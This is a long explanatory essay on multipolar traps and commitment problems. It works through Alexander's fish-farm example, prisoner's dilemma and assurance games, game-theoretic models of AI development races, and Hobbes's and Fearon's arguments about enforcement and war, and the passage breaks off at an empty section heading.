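# Moloch and multipolar traps: does stable peace need coercive enforcement?

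## What is a multipolar trap, and what is claimed about escaping it?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which several competitors each gain by giving up something they all value, so that all end up worse off. The competitors can be people, companies, states or animals. In his blog essay *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) called the competitive pressure behind such traps Moloch, a name he took from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". In the Bible, Moloch is an idol to which the Canaanites sacrificed children, and Ginsberg used the name for industrial civilisation, with its prisons, smokestacks and armies. Alexander read the poem as an answer to the question of who maintains a system that everyone hates. He argues that nobody does, and that talking as if a demon were in charge is useful mainly because it makes this clear.

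One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and time to make art. Their numbers grow until food runs short, and then a sect that gives up art to spend more time foraging loses fewer members than the others. After enough generations no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it dies out. Another example is military spending, which by his figures takes up 5% to 30% of large countries' budgets. All these countries would be better off if none had an army, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion. *Moloch*, an entry by Ruby and Ravid in the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum (a discussion site for researchers), adds the case of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with their peers. They lose that time and end up with no more grant money than before.

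All of these cases follow the same pattern. Competitors want one thing, such as food, security or funding, and can gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value. Those who refuse fall behind those who accept, or disappear. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, no one has an advantage, and what they gave up is still lost. Alexander expected this to repeat until nothing is left to sacrifice, though he named four things that restrain the process, including coordination.

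Ruby and Ravid define Moloch more briefly as a bad equilibrium that no individual can leave on their own. That fits the scientists better than the rats, because a scientist compares the alternatives and picks the grant application, whereas no rat has to choose anything for the foraging sects to outlive the artistic ones. So a trap can work through choice or through selection, and selection would trap even competitors who never thought about it.

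### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander took his most fully worked-out example from his own older text, Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). In the 2014 essay he called this example the core of his objection to libertarianism, though by the time he reposted the older text he had moved on from some of its thinking.

A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. If the water were clean, each would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit, including its own, by $1 a month. A filter stops all of a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms run without a filter, a farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars a month and a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k*.

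| Farms without a filter | A farm with a filter earns | A farm without one earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

Suppose that everyone starts with a filter. A farmer named Steve gets tired of paying for his and disconnects it. He saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he is $299 better off. The other 999 farms lose $999 between them, but Steve bears none of that loss. His neighbours notice that he earns $999 to their $699, and they start to disconnect too. Once 301 filters are off, even the farms without filters earn less than the $700 that everyone earned at the start. Farmers still have a reason to disconnect, because each one who does gains $299, however many others have already done so.

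The slide ends when all thousand filters are off and nobody earns anything. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its choice alone. A farmer who switched a filter back on would go from earning nothing to losing $299 a month. Everyone filtering is not an equilibrium, because each farmer would gain by turning the filter off. The lake is a many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) introduces with two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both keep quiet. Similarly, a farmer does best as the only one without a filter ($999), next best when everyone filters ($700), worse when everyone pollutes ($0), and worst as the only one who filters (−$299).

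Steve is a free rider in the early months because he benefits from the others' restraint without sharing its cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* lists three conditions that produce the problem. What each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. The problem can exist without any free riders. When every filter is off, there is no clean water to enjoy at the others' expense, but the incentive to leave the filters off remains.

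The ruined lake is also a coordination failure, meaning that the group ended up with an outcome that every member likes less than another they could have reached together. Alexander calls the lake a coordination problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps that term for cases where people want compatible things and lack information, like two friends who agree to meet at the cathedral and go to different cathedrals. The fish farmers have the information they need, and they would still turn off their filters even if they all agreed with every number in the table above.

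A multipolar trap needs four things: a private gain from breaking ranks, a cost that falls mostly on others, no means of tying everyone's choices together, and people who would prefer the other outcome. It does not need stupid or malicious people. In the story, Steve himself goes round the lake asking for a pact once his profit has dropped to $600. The fourth condition is easy to overlook. Alexander's essay includes a factory owner who would like to pay his workers more but would lose his business to cheaper rivals. The blogger behind Nintil, in a long reply to the essay, objected that real sweatshop owners do not seem to care very much about their workers. If so, low pay is what the owners want, and no agreement among them would change it. Whether or not that is true of sweatshops, it seems right that a bad outcome is a multipolar trap only if the parties themselves would take the better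 one if it were on offer.

### The pact and the king

Every farmer except Mike signs Steve's pact. Mike then earns $999 to the signers' $699, and the pact fails as signers gradually leave it. Yet the pact can benefit its members even without Mike. If *m* farms filter and the rest do not, each filtering farm earns *m* − 300 dollars, so any pact with more than 300 members leaves them better off than the ruined lake would. But each member would earn $299 more by leaving, as long as the others stayed.

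Alexander's remedy was for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter. If every offender were caught, any fine over $299 a month would deter them. If the king's inspectors caught only one offender in ten each month, the fine would have to exceed $2,990. The farmers could pay a lot for enforcement and still come out ahead, because a fully filtered lake earns $700,000 a month more than a ruined one. The king could also compel Mike, who never signed the farmers' contract and so wasn't bound by it.

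Alexander chose fish farming because dividing up the lake would not solve the problem, since waste drifts across property lines. He answered the objection that farmers would keep a sensible pact without a king by saying that real fishermen had not, and pointed to the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada. This one case shows that pacts can fail to form, but not that they always do.

In the 2014 essay he argued more generally that government has two active ingredients, laws and violence, or "more abstractly agreements plus enforcement mechanism", and that many other things have both. In his example, a teacher can punish students who cheat at school, but students can also enforce their own rule against cheating by shunning and distrusting cheaters. He said friendships, traditions, guilds, religions and criminal gangs work the same way.

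Enforcement of this kind does not have to serve anyone. Alexander imagined a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, complains about one or fails to enforce one. The system persists even though nobody rules the country and everybody hates it. The Nintil blogger replied that somebody would eventually confide in their family, the family would not kill them, and the secret would spread from household to household until the system collapsed. This is a good reply for that country, because once the shocks stopped, nobody would gain by starting them again. It would not help the fish farmers, because each of them would still gain $299 by defecting, however much they talked to each other.

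### Four grades of restraint

The claim that cooperation needs enforcement settles little of the argument if "enforcement" includes both shunning a classmate and sending in the police. It helps to separate four grades of restraint by what happens to someone who abandons it.

| Grade | What a rule-breaker faces | In an exam room | On the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional restraint | Nothing; the others hold back anyway | A student stays honest in a class full of cheats | A farmer filters whatever the neighbours do |
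| Conditional restraint | The others stop holding back as well | Students stay honest as long as their classmates do | Farmers filter as long as the rest do |
| Sanctions by the parties | A penalty from the other parties | Classmates shun a cheat | Neighbours refuse to lend a polluter their boats |
| Central enforcement | A penalty from an authority over them all | The school expels a cheat | The king fines a polluter |

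Coercive enforcement means threatening to harm someone for breaking a rule, beyond ending cooperation with them. It consists of sanctions by the parties and central enforcement. Sanctions can differ only slightly from conditional restraint. Students who stop lending notes to someone who never lends hers have only ended an exchange, but if they also stop speaking to her, they have added a harm. The difference matters on the lake because a farmer who switches off a filter in response to Steve takes $1 each from Steve and every neighbour who is still filtering, while refusing to lend Steve a boat hurts only Steve.

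### Three positions on the way out

People who accept all of the lake's arithmetic still disagree about what it takes to escape.

Some hold that voluntary restraint, unconditional or conditional, can be enough. The Nintil blogger argued that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare, that most dealings repeat, that norms develop around the ones that matter, and that even actual prisoners often cooperate when they play the game. On this view, Alexander's pessimism comes largely from assuming that people are 100% selfish, and would nearly vanish if he assumed 95%. That figure isn't meant literally, but the lake example allows a rough check. A farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total, so he would keep it on only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at 30 cents or more of his own money. If being 95% selfish means valuing it at five cents, that falls well short.

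Conditional restraint has better prospects, at least in small groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes David Hume, who observed around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand people could never manage it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the burden to the rest. Group size matters even if no farmer responds to what the others do. Suppose the lake had only a few farms, and their combined pollution still wiped out every farm's profit. With three farms, each farm's waste would cost that farm itself $333 a month, more than the price of the filter, so even a perfectly selfish farmer would run one. With four farms, the figure drops to $250, which is less than the filter's price, and the trap returns. What conditional restraint could achieve in a larger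 group depends on whether the farmers face the same choice every month, which the one-round story leaves out.

A second camp thinks that promises and reciprocity are too weak by themselves, but that the parties can punish defectors without a higher authority. Alexander's general claim about agreements and enforcement is compatible with this, given what he counts as enforcement. His critic, the Nintil blogger, also comes close to this view by advising the rats to agree on limits to what they eat and "agree to punish defectors", which is no longer purely voluntary restraint. But punishing is usually a burden on the punisher, and every farmer would rather leave it to the neighbours, so the free rider problem that arose with the filters arises again with the penalties.

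The remaining position is that the parties can escape the trap only under an authority over all of them. Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for this in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that without a power strong enough to punish attacks, people live in a war of all against all, which is worse for everyone, including those who manage to defend themselves. He concluded that each person therefore has reason to want a sovereign whose penalties make keeping the peace in everyone's own interest. The King of the Lake is the same idea on a smaller scale. Alexander also applied it to relations between countries, and thought a truly effective world government would end international arms races fairly quickly.

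Hobbes also thought the sovereign's power had to be undivided and unlimited, but most political scientists disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a ruler without limits is free to persecute opponents, which raises the stakes of every contest over who rules and often causes the conflict the ruler was supposed to prevent. Alexander saw the danger too. He argued that governments fall into traps of their own because they consist of people competing for jobs and status, but that putting one person above all competition means living with that person's whims. He called this trade-off between discoordination and tyranny a really hard problem, though his essay ends by hoping for a single "Gardener" powerful enough to keep all competition in check.

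## Is every race a prisoner's dilemma?

Each farmer on the lake would gain by turning off their filter even if every neighbour kept theirs running. That makes the lake a prisoner's dilemma, but some races lack this incentive. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to race for a powerful new weapon or hold back. The table gives three versions of their situation. Higher numbers are better for the state making the choice, and its rival faces the same numbers.

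| Outcome for a state | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| It races alone | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the assurance game, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), perhaps because the weapon is expensive and could harm its owner. If it expects the rival to race, it should race (2 rather than 0). The game is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who trap a stag together all eat well, but if one runs off after a hare, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry.

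Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria of this game. Two states that are already racing are stuck, because a state that stops alone sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. But neither wants to cheat the other, so each would stop if it were confident that the other would too.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above two-thirds. A state that put the odds at fifty-fifty would race, but one whose inspectors made it 90% sure of its rival's restraint would hold back without anyone threatening it.

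The prisoner's dilemma differs from this game in one payoff, with racing alone now worth 5. Racing is therefore worth 2 + 3*p* on average, which is always more than the 4*p* from restraint. Complete trust lowers the gain from racing from 2 to 1, so even a state certain of its rival's restraint would race.

### What a penalty changes

A penalty can remove it. As with the king's fines on the lake, the effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If the expected penalty is 1, racing alone is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Above 1, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. At 2, a state that races against a racing rival gets 0, the same as it would get by holding back, so restraint is at least as good as racing whatever the rival does.

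A penalty between 1 and 2 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the states still need some trust. With an expected penalty of 1.5, restraint is the better choice for a state if its rival is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Penalties and trust can therefore partly replace each other, and a penalty too small to deter a state on its own may still be worth having. This assumes that somebody would impose the penalty and that both states expect it.

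Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both get the worst outcome. A state in this position wants to race if its rival will hold back, and to hold back if its rival will race, so in equilibrium one races and the other doesn't. The more a state trusts its rival to hold back, the more reason it has to race. With the numbers in the table, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is less than two-thirds likely to do the same. A state known for unconditional restraint would therefore give its rival a reason to race.

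### Weapons and the security dilemma

The payoffs between states depend partly on the weapons they have. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) observed that many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. He argued that because no government stands above them, states can benefit from cooperating if others reciprocate but may face disaster if others don't. Even states that are all satisfied with the status quo may therefore fail to reach shared goals.

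He thought two things make this dilemma better or worse. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is easier, a state that holds back alone loses less, and a state that arms alone gains less. In the numbers above, cutting the value of racing alone from 5 to 3 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If the value of holding back alone then rises from 0 to 1, the trust a state needs to hold back falls from two-thirds to a half.

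The other is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress cannot invade, so a state that builds fortresses protects itself without alarming its neighbours and gives them some evidence of its intentions. Being able to tell the weapons apart mainly affects *p*, the rival's estimate of how likely the state is to hold back. States are in most danger when attack is easier and the weapons look alike, because even peaceful states then have reason to arm heavily and strike early. They are safest when defence is easier and the weapons look different. If attack is easier but the weapons look different, peaceful states can at least recognise an aggressor and prepare. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, states still alarm each other, though most can be safe at the same time.

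Leaders' beliefs about weapons matter as much as the weapons themselves. Before the First World War, European governments generally thought that attack had the advantage, but the trench warfare that followed favored defenders.

### AI races where losing is as bad as disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, sets a limit on how bad a disaster can be. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

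A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's AI succeeds. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Two such teams, with a maximum capability of 2, run no risk of disaster if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, the risk is 60% at full enmity and 20% at half enmity.

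Armstrong and colleagues were themselves surprised that information raised the danger. It does so because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind will cut corners to stay in front. Knowing how close a rival is to winning is different from knowing whether it is holding back, which was the information that offered a way out of the assurance game. An inspector in a rival's laboratory could easily find out both.

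### AI races where disaster is worse than losing

In later models, a disaster can be much worse than losing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries on course to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by putting less into safety. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the danger.

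Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings a reward of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a loss of *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the reward is larger and in an assurance game if the loss is larger. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the reward is 2.

| Outcome for a country | Cost of danger 1 | Cost of danger 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
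| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3 | 1 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

Under these payoffs, restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival will also show restraint is greater than the reward divided by the cost. This threshold is two-thirds with a cost of 3 and a tenth with a cost of 20. With a cost of 1 it is 2, which no probability can reach. The ratio therefore determines both whether trust can work and how much of it the countries need.

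Abraham and colleagues think an AGI race is unlikely to be a game of chicken. In their model, one country accelerating is enough to create the full danger, so its rival gains nothing by holding back. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the danger, because a country might then do better to let its rival race alone.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reached a similar result from a different starting point. Root first had the United States and China play a single game with economic growth as the prize, and the outcome was mutual sabotage. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes made the rivalry worse. Adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate, however, could create conditions for cooperation.

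A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models the danger as a probability. If nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, both sides get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side wins as much as the other loses. If it loses control, both sides suffer doom. The race becomes an assurance game once the chance of doom multiplied by its badness exceeds the chance of a controlled win multiplied by its value. The threshold is a 10% chance of doom if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

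According to the post, an agreement is feasible in theory from those points on. But it can work despite much doubt only if the danger is well past the crossing point. At exactly 10%, each side would have to be certain of the other's restraint. With the same payoffs, each side would need to be 63% sure if the chance of doom were 15%, and 44% sure if it were 20%.

The post replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, he wrote, but making AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. The post answers that how badly a side would lose doesn't affect which game it is in. That is correct, because the size of the loss doesn't change whether a side does better by racing against a restrained rival. But it does change how confident a side must be that its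 rival will hold back too. If holding back alone is worth −10 instead of 0 in the assurance game at the start of this section, the required confidence rises from 67% to 92%. Ash's worry doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma, but it is a reason to demand much better verification.

### Is fear of the technology enough?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the case for racing to build superintelligence, but argue that they count against racing. The premises are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those premises, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden leap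 in ability needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, a few people would have overwhelming power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and call this a trust dilemma, or assurance game.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone (their table lists the column player's payoff first). With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This helps explain why they think verification could be far from perfect and a treaty would probably not need enforcement.

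Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It regards both outcomes as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. The example leaves out the risk of war and the risk to democracy, and adding them would lower that threshold. Still, a treaty that works at 11% confidence is very different from one that needs 90%, and showing that racing is dangerous doesn't establish which kind of treaty states would be negotiating.

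Katzke and Futerman also suggest that fear of war "may be enforcement enough". But a threat to attack a rival's data centres is a threat to do more than stop cooperating, which makes it a sanction imposed by the parties themselves. The race Katzke and Futerman describe is therefore an assurance game partly because its payoffs already include coercive enforcement. Without such a threat, restraint would have to rest on fear of losing control and fear of what superintelligence would do to domestic politics.

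In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out how strong the fear of losing control would have to be. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold posts at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause or race. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk if the pausing state wins, but makes it less likely to win. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both sides.

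If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is set at 0.1, the lower of the two values the paper uses, the formulas give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to a safe win | What each state should do |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause if it trusts the rival to pause |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

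Doubling the model's measure of technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to secure a win. In the bottom row, even unconditional restraint is in a state's own interest, because a state that pauses may still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe. This cannot happen in the model of Abraham and colleagues, where one racer is enough to create the full danger. "Pausing" in this model is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium under which nobody gets superintelligence, so the boundaries for a real moratorium could be quite different.

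The model also includes cases in which neither trust nor fear stops the laggard from racing. Suppose that the frontrunner's lead gives it an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The frontrunner should then pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard should race even if it is certain that the frontrunner has paused, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Better information would not change the laggard's choice, but an expected penalty equal to about 9% of the value of a safe win would be enough to deter it.

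### When leaders disagree about the danger

All these results depend on what leaders believe about the danger and the prize. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment and list differing perceptions as a limitation. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a catastrophe as an objective fact and leave beliefs to future work.

According to the forum post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Yet their companies and countries have kept developing the technology. They might value the prize more than they fear the danger, or they might equally be willing to stop if they trusted the others to stop. Racing is the right move in an assurance game too when the others are racing, so their behavior doesn't show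 which game they are in. Seeing how one of them acted after learning that the others had stopped would be more informative.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, argues that racing is the better choice for AI developers whatever the others do. As evidence it cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But a drone poses little danger to the side that launches it compared with the reward, so both kinds of model would predict the escalation. The example is therefore weak evidence about races to build a technology that could destroy its owner.

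Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. Most of this evidence concerns researchers and the public rather than heads of government, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Their conclusion also assumes that nothing else changes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the forum post quotes, argued in 2024 that governments that take the danger seriously will also realise that military and economic dominance is at stake. If fear of the danger and the desire to win grow at the same rate, the ratio between them does not change.

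Cooperation is harder when countries disagree about the danger. Using the two columns of the AGI table, suppose one country puts the danger at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The sceptical country will accelerate whatever the other does. The worried country knows this and accelerates too, although it would have kept to an agreement with a country that shared its fears. Suspicion alone can have the same effect. If both countries put the danger at 3, but each thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is a sceptic, both will accelerate.

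So whether an agreement needs penalties depends on its least worried member. In this example, an expected penalty of just over 1 would stop the sceptical country from accelerating, and the worried one would need none. The sceptic has a reason to accept the penalty, because it gets 6 if both hold back and 5 if both accelerate. A leader who saw no danger would expect 6 either way, so would have no reason to sign.

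## Why can rivals who both prefer peace fail to promise it?

Two states can agree about the danger of a conflict and prefer the same settlement, but still be unable to reach it because one of them will later have a reason to break its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is central to the classic argument for government and to a modern theory of why wars happen.

### Hobbes's case for a common power

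In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in ability. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. He also takes people's contentment with their own share of wisdom as a sign that wisdom is distributed equally. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot both enjoy become enemies.

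Rivals' equal power to kill each other could just as well keep the peace, since it makes attacking dangerous. The assumption of equality also fits states badly, because a small state like Luxembourg could not destroy a large one like France.

He then gives three causes of quarrel. The first is competition, in which people fight for gain. But competition also gives them a reason to bargain. People who want the same field can often divide it, or one can buy the other out, and they may lose more by fighting than the field is worth.

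Hobbes's argument depends more on distrust, which he calls diffidence. Anyone who plants a field must expect others to join forces and take the crop, and perhaps the farmer's life or freedom too. He thought the most reasonable protection was to strike first and keep mastering others until nobody left was strong enough to be a threat. Even people content with what they have must do this, because some people enjoy conquest and would otherwise become more powerful than them. This follows only if attacking is safer than waiting. Where defence has the advantage, as Jervis pointed out, people can survive behind their walls. Someone who tries to master everyone also gives the others a reason to unite against them.

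The third cause is glory. People fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" because they want others to respect them. A few such people would be enough to frighten the rest. But wanting respect can also lead people to keep their word, since others admire those who do.

Hobbes concluded that people with no common power over them live in a state of war. By war he meant a period in which everyone knows that others are willing to fight, even if no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days. In such a period, he argued, nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can be sure of keeping the results. He cited as evidence that people lock their doors at night, and their chests against their own servants, even when laws and officers protect them. But locked doors are evidence that some people steal, which is far short of a war of all against all. He also cited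 the way people live during civil wars, which is stronger evidence, though a civil war is often a fight over who will be the common power.

In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes writes that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He defines a covenant in chapter 14 as an agreement in which at least one side has to be trusted to do its part later. He thought promises have no strength of their own and hold only through fear of what will follow if someone breaks them, so people in this condition could not secure peace simply by promising to leave each other alone.

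People keep many promises that no court would enforce, often because they want others to trust them again. Hobbes partly accepted this. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, a "fool" thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever he would gain by it, and Hobbes replies that nobody would knowingly take such a person into an alliance. On this view, concern for reputation can sometimes make people keep their promises, a role Hobbes elsewhere reserves for coercive power.

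Hobbes's remedy was for each person to transfer their right to govern themselves to one man or assembly, on condition that everyone else did the same. But this is also a promise, and people would have to make it before anyone had the power to enforce it. If they can keep that promise, it is unclear why they could not keep others. Hobbes also allowed for states that begin with conquest, which avoids the difficulty but makes the agreement much less voluntary.

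Hobbes wrote that kings face each other like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries, which is war by his own definition. But he added that this does not cause the misery that war between individuals does, because rulers who guard their borders protect their subjects' work. That misery was his reason for wanting a sovereign, so without it the case for a sovereign over states is much weaker. But he was writing three centuries before nuclear weapons, and a king's forts cannot protect anyone's work from those.

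### Why isn't there always a deal?

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rivals fight instead of settling, a question Hobbes had left open. War destroys lives and property, so whatever its outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome without fighting. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz had written that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon thought this incomplete, because the lack of anything to prevent war does not explain why anyone would choose an option that leaves both sides worse off.

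In his example, two rivals have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for a 50% chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each ($50 minus the $20), so any split that gives each at least $31 leaves both better off than war.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are dividing a prize. A's chance of winning a war is *p*, and war would cost A and B *a* and *b*, measured as shares of the prize. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is the combined cost of war, so there is always some room for a deal. Relative strength shifts the range but does not remove it. A weak state would have to accept a small share, but both sides would still prefer that to fighting.

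The calculation assumes that leaders do not seek risk and that they feel the costs of war themselves. Fearon thought wars caused by irrational leaders, or by leaders whose soldiers and citizens bear the costs, were important in practice. He set them aside to ask why even rational leaders might fight, and proposed three answers: private information that they have reason to misrepresent, promises they cannot be relied on to keep, and stakes they cannot divide.

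### Reasons to bluff

If both rivals in the $100 example are sure they will win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. But they cannot both be right, and a rational leader whose rival is just as confident should wonder what the rival knows. They could find a deal by sharing what they know, but according to Fearon, they don't because each gains by appearing stronger or more determined than it is. If A asks B whether it would fight over some piece of land, B will give whatever answer makes A demand least, so A learns nothing from the reply.

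On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning sounded like the bluster he expected. To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would not dare to do, such as mobilising its army, and this can itself bring war closer.

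Sometimes a state would weaken itself by telling a rival the truth about its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw little reason to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining how it planned to win, because Russia would then have prepared for the attack.

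An authority that punished broken agreements would do little to stop bluffing, because rivals bluff before they have made an agreement. Trusted inspectors would help more, though they can count guns more easily than they can measure a government's willingness to use them.

Private information also leaves much unexplained. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that private information explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. Powell also cited Britain in 1939, where the government became less willing to accommodate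 Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted.

### Stakes that nobody can divide

Rivals can divide a stake that seems indivisible by paying each other, trading one issue for another, taking turns or drawing lots. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts between families. He doubts that many stakes are indivisible by nature, although domestic politics can rule out the available ways of dividing them. For example, the Franco-Prussian War was set off in 1870 by a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody then would have suggested alternating kings.

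Powell argued that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose that a prize worth 100 cannot be divided, that A has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and that war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is worth 48 to A and 32 to B on average. Drawing lots with the same odds is worth 60 and 40, so both should prefer it. But the loser of the draw gets nothing and could do better by fighting, so the lottery works only if the loser is bound by the result, as in binding arbitration.

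### The temptation to strike first

Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Fearon observes that without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a single betrayal leaves the victim dead and unable to retaliate.

A bargaining model can show when the distrust that Hobbes described justifies an attack. Suppose that two states dispute a prize worth 100, that war costs each of them 10, and that whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. A surprise attack is worth 55 to either state, and no division of 100 gives both of them 55. If the attacker's chance is only 55%, an attack is worth 45, so both states do better with an even split. Peace cannot be sustained when the advantage of moving first (30 points in the first case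 and 10 in the second) is greater than the combined cost of war, which is 20 here.

Fearon doubted that any real crisis had gone that far. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the advantages of attack, but they did not conclude that one side was bound to attack whatever they agreed. They had, after all, been living at peace with the same weapons. Smaller advantages still matter because they leave fewer safe deals.

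### When one side is getting stronger

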